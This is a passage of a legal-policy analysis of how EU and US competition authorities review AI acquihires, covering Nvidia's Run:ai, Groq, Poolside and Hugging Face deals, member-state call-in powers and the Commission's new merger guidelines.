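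The FTC is also conducting a much broader investigation of Microsoft, which is easy to confuse with this inquiry. In late 2024 it sent the company a formal demand for information, mostly about software licensing. *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that about a third of the questions concerned AI and reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. By February 2026 the FTC was also questioning Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Neither account connects this investigation with Inflection.

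## Scrutiny of acquihires since the ruling, October 2024 to December 2026

After the Illumina/Grail ruling, states with call-in powers could still refer below-threshold deals to the Commission, because those powers gave them jurisdiction to review them. The Commission accepted such a referral less than two months after the judgment.

### Call-in powers and Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai

By 2025 Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden had call-in powers, but the Netherlands still did not. Sweden and Denmark can use theirs only if the merging companies have a minimum combined turnover in the country, which a large buyer can often reach alone. Ireland has no turnover requirement.

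Under a power Italy introduced in 2022, its competition authority can demand notification of a deal up to six months after completion. The companies must meet one of the two national turnover thresholds or have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and the authority must find concrete risks to competition in Italy.

The authority used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing work among AI chips. Nvidia was buying the whole company, so the deal was clearly a concentration. But Run:ai's revenues were negligible, as EU Reporter noted, and the deal fell below the EU and Italian thresholds. Nvidia notified the deal in Italy at the authority's demand, Italy asked the Commission to take over, and the Commission accepted on 31 October 2024. In December the Commission cleared the purchase without conditions. It thought that Nvidia was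 probably dominant in graphics chips for data centres, but that customers would still have alternatives to Run:ai's software.

Nvidia nevertheless sued the Commission on 10 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation of Run:ai Labs acquisition*. Nvidia already had clearance for the deal, so the case matters mostly for later deals. In its application, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, Nvidia asks the General Court to annul the decision to accept the referral, arguing that the Commission misinterpreted Article 22 and breached the Illumina/Grail judgment. Verdict quotes Nvidia's objection to "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers".

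Nvidia's argument about legal certainty is reasonable. That concern was important in Illumina/Grail, and a company below every turnover threshold still cannot be sure that no authority will call in its deal. But the Commission's position fits the rest of that judgment better, since Italy had the power to review Nvidia's deal under Italian law.

Several governments want to keep this route open. Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Norway joined the case on the Commission's side, while the US technology lobby Chamber of Progress supported Nvidia (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*). Most of these states had no call-in power of their own in 2025. They might still benefit from another state's power by joining its referral, although after Illumina/Grail it is doubtful whether a state can join if its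 own law doesn't cover the merger.

The General Court scheduled a hearing for 11 and 12 March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026). Nvidia told the judges that the referral was another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to expand its powers (MLex, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). This question is difficult for Nvidia because an Italian court could have annulled the call-in if the Italian authority had misused its power, and the referral would then have lost its basis. But judges' questions are a poor guide to how they will rule, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

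Call-in powers would remain if Nvidia won. The Italian authority could still demand notification and review a deal itself, but it might not be able to refer the case to the Commission.

Italy could have used its power over the Inflection deal only briefly after the Illumina/Grail judgment. If Microsoft and Inflection completed their deal when they announced it on 19 March 2024, Italy's six months to do so ended around 19 September, one day after the Commission dropped the case. The Italian authority would also have had to decide that the deal was a concentration and threatened competition in Italy.

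### When the period for a referral begins

On 2 July 2025 the General Court clarified when a merger counts as "made known" to a state, which starts the 15 working days for requesting a referral. The case concerned the brewer Brasserie Nationale's plan to buy the drinks distributor Boissons Heintz. Luxembourg, which could still make referrals because it had no merger law, had asked the Commission to review the purchase.

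The General Court upheld the Commission's decision to accept the case. It held that the period for requesting a referral begins only when someone actively sends the national authority enough information for a preliminary assessment of the Article 22 conditions, so a public announcement is not enough. On this interpretation, Microsoft's March 2024 announcement did not make the later referral requests for the Inflection deal late.

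The ruling helps authorities that want to examine acquihires. A buyer that regards its deal as ordinary hiring has little reason to send anyone a description of it, so the period may not begin for months. Companies can start the period themselves by writing to every authority that might be interested, but this is close to the informal system that the Court of Justice called inefficient in Illumina/Grail.

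### Price thresholds and abuse of dominance

Austria, like Germany, has a transaction value threshold. The price must exceed €200 million, half the German amount, and the target must have substantial operations in Austria. Recent AI deals easily exceed both countries' amounts. The requirement for local operations is harder to meet, and the German authority found that Inflection did not meet it. If a deal meets both conditions, the country has jurisdiction and can ask the Commission to take the case.

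The Towercast judgment of March 2023 (C-449/21) allows competition authorities to review an acquisition after it has closed, under the rules on abuse of dominance. Towercast, a French company that transmits television signals, had complained that its dominant competitor TDF had bought another rival, Itas. The purchase fell below the EU and French thresholds, and no state had referred it to the Commission. The Court of Justice allowed a review but set a demanding test. The buyer must already be dominant, and the purchase must substantially impede competition, not merely strengthen the buyer's position.

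Within a week of the judgment, Belgium's competition authority used it to open a case against the telecoms company Proximus over its purchase of a smaller rival, edpnet. The authority closed the case after Proximus sold edpnet, so an investigation of this kind can undo a deal even without a final decision.

The rules on abuse of dominance apply whether or not a deal is a concentration, so using them avoids the main legal argument about acquihires. They would have been of little use against Microsoft, however, because Copilot was still a minor chatbot in early 2024. Nvidia is a more plausible target, at least when it makes a deal with another chip company.

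### Later deals of the same kind

Acquihires continued, and the amounts grew. The prices below come from the press, and the last column covers inquiries that have become public.

| Deal | Date | Reported price | Who moved | US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | about $330 million | founders and much of the team | Federal Trade Commission |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | both founders and some researchers | Justice Department |
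| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | about $2.4 billion | chief executive and part of the team | none known |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17–20 billion | founder and other staff | Justice Department |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | 109 staff | none known |

Neither the Commission nor Britain's CMA appears to have announced a review of any of these five deals.

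Groq designs chips for running AI models, so it competes with Nvidia's main business. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. The price was $17 billion according to *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (Reuters, 2026), but $20 billion according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The Reuters article mentions the hiring of "several" executives, while *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权* (杨), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that most of Groq's employees moved.

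Groq was valued at about $7 billion before the deal, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, on the same site. Nvidia therefore paid more than twice the value of the whole company for a licence that Groq can also sell to others. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection a small fraction of its last valuation. The high price suggests that the team, or the effect on Groq as a competitor, was very valuable to Nvidia. It doesn't prove that Nvidia wanted to avoid a review, since a company in a hurry might also pay such a premium.

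The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia designed the deal for that purpose. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters reports that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Officials may still find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that US antitrust law usually looks for a change of control, and that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. US investigators would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger. EU authorities would start from a somewhat better position because EU law expressly covers control gained by contract, although no EU court has applied this to an acquihire.

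Nvidia's deal with Poolside came while the Groq inquiry was under way. Poolside develops AI models that write software and has offices in the United States and Paris. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence and to hire 109 people, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion, which excludes the licence fee. The Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026) reports in *輝達付60億美元取得Poolside AI模型授權 吸納對方員工* that Poolside's three founders will stay and that the company will remain independent. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its existing investors by the end of 2027. In a letter to those investors, Poolside denied that the deal was an acquisition or an acquihire.

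The founders' decision to stay distinguishes Poolside from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. If Poolside keeps enough engineers to develop its models, it could remain a competitor, and the case for treating the deal as a merger would be weaker. But Nvidia will have a licence, part of the team and a larger stake in the company, which together may give it more influence over Poolside than Microsoft's licence gave it over Inflection.

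Poolside's Paris office gives it a closer connection to the EU than Inflection had, but the EU thresholds depend on sales, not offices. A call-in is still possible in principle. If the companies completed the deal in August 2026, Italy's six-month call-in period runs until February 2027.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy the AI company Hugging Face outright. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share open AI models and data. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department is already asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of a Reuters report that Stan quotes. Officials also want to know whether Nvidia could use the platform against its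 rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open.

The main practical difference from an acquihire is timing. The US authorities can examine the purchase before Nvidia owns the company, but Groq's founder had already left when the Justice Department began asking questions.

Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) expected significant concern from EU regulators because of the deal's size and its effect on Europe's control over its own AI. No EU review appears to have become public by early December 2026. The purchase is clearly a concentration, but the Commission can't review it on that basis alone. Hugging Face would need EU sales of more than €100 million to meet even the lower set of thresholds, and the price of nearly $13 billion doesn't count towards them. Otherwise, a member state would have to refer the case to the Commission,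 as happened with Run:ai, or the companies would have to request a referral themselves, which they could do only if at least three member states could review the deal.

### The new Merger Guidelines

If Nvidia notifies the Commission of the purchase in 2027, the Commission will assess it under new guidelines. The Commission adopted them on 7 December 2026 for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). They replace separate guidelines from 2004 and 2008, give the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, and introduce an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that involve research projects or innovative start-ups and that the Commission considers harmless.

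The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 may differ from the final text. Debevoise's *EU Publishes New Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the Commission would examine whether a merger significantly impeded rivalry in innovation, even if the buyer did not withdraw a particular product. This test suits acquihires better than one based on discontinued products. Pi, for example, stayed online after most of Inflection's team left, but the effort to improve it had largely moved to Microsoft.

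The draft shield depended on the type of overlap between the companies. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* and Slaughter and May describe these conditions:

| Overlap between the companies | Condition for the shield in the draft |
|---|---|
| One company's research project and the other's existing market | combined share of no more than 40%, and at least three independent competitors with comparable projects remain |
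| Two research projects | at least three independent competing innovators remain |
| General ability to innovate | combined share of no more than 25%, both in the relevant area of innovation and in the industry's research |
| A research project and a supplier, customer or closely related market | share of no more than 40% in the related market |

The shield could also apply to some purchases of start-ups that did not meet these conditions, provided the buyer was neither the largest firm in the market nor a "gatekeeper", a very large platform that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”* notes that this exception narrows the shield in some cases and expands it in others.

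Microsoft is a gatekeeper, so it could not have used the exception for Inflection and would have needed to meet the ordinary conditions. Whether it met them might have depended on whether the Commission counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. On the British figures, Copilot and Pi together were far below the 40% limit, but with ChatGPT they were well above it.

All of this concerns how the Commission assesses a merger once it has the case. The EU Merger Regulation sets the turnover thresholds and the conditions for a referral, and guidelines cannot change them. An acquihire from a company with turnover as low as Inflection's would still need a referral before the Commission could review it.

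### The dispute over reviewing acquihires

The US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate several of these deals, including Nvidia's with Groq. According to 许, the senators regard the deals as mergers in all but name, which let companies combine staff, information and resources while avoiding the usual review. They worry that a start-up can survive as a company but cease to be a serious competitor. Stanciuc makes the same point about Groq, which still exists and can license its technology but may not be able to compete as it did before.

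Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed", saying it rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. Stanciuc replies that this defends the deal's outcome but does not explain its structure. But the outcome also matters, because a deal can avoid review without harming anyone. The CMA found that the Inflection deal was a merger and still cleared it.

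Defenders of acquihires also point to workers' freedom to change jobs. This is a strong argument against interfering with individual job offers, particularly where companies compete hard for specialists, but it is less convincing when the two employers also negotiate a large payment and a waiver of legal claims. An acquihire may leave some employees behind. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and part of its team, but most of the staff stayed at the company, which the start-up Cognition bought a few days later. As Debevoise notes, the draft guidelines recognised that a merger can reduce competition between employers and so lead to lower pay or worse conditions. An acquihire could have this effect if only a few companies can employ a certain kind of AI researcher.

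These deals give investors a way out of companies that cannot pay for their own growth. Inflection's investors, for example, recovered money that they might otherwise have lost. If authorities made such exits harder, investors might put less money into new AI companies. But if the most reliable exit is a deal with one of the largest technology companies, start-ups have less reason to build a business that could challenge those companies. The few AI deals so far are too recent to show which effect is larger.

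Companies also want to know in advance whether a deal needs approval. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95% without conditions. These figures give little support to either side of the debate over wider powers, because most of the mergers were large enough to require notification and few resembled an acquihire. Opponents can argue that more reviews would delay many harmless deals to catch a few bad ones, and supporters can reply that a company with a harmless deal has little to fear.

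Acquihires are also hard to reverse after the fact. An authority can order a company to sell shares or a factory, but it cannot order engineers to return to their former employer. It could require the buyer to release them from non-compete clauses or give up its licence, but neither would necessarily restore the start-up. This favours early review, which call-in powers with short deadlines can provide if the authority learns of the deal in time.
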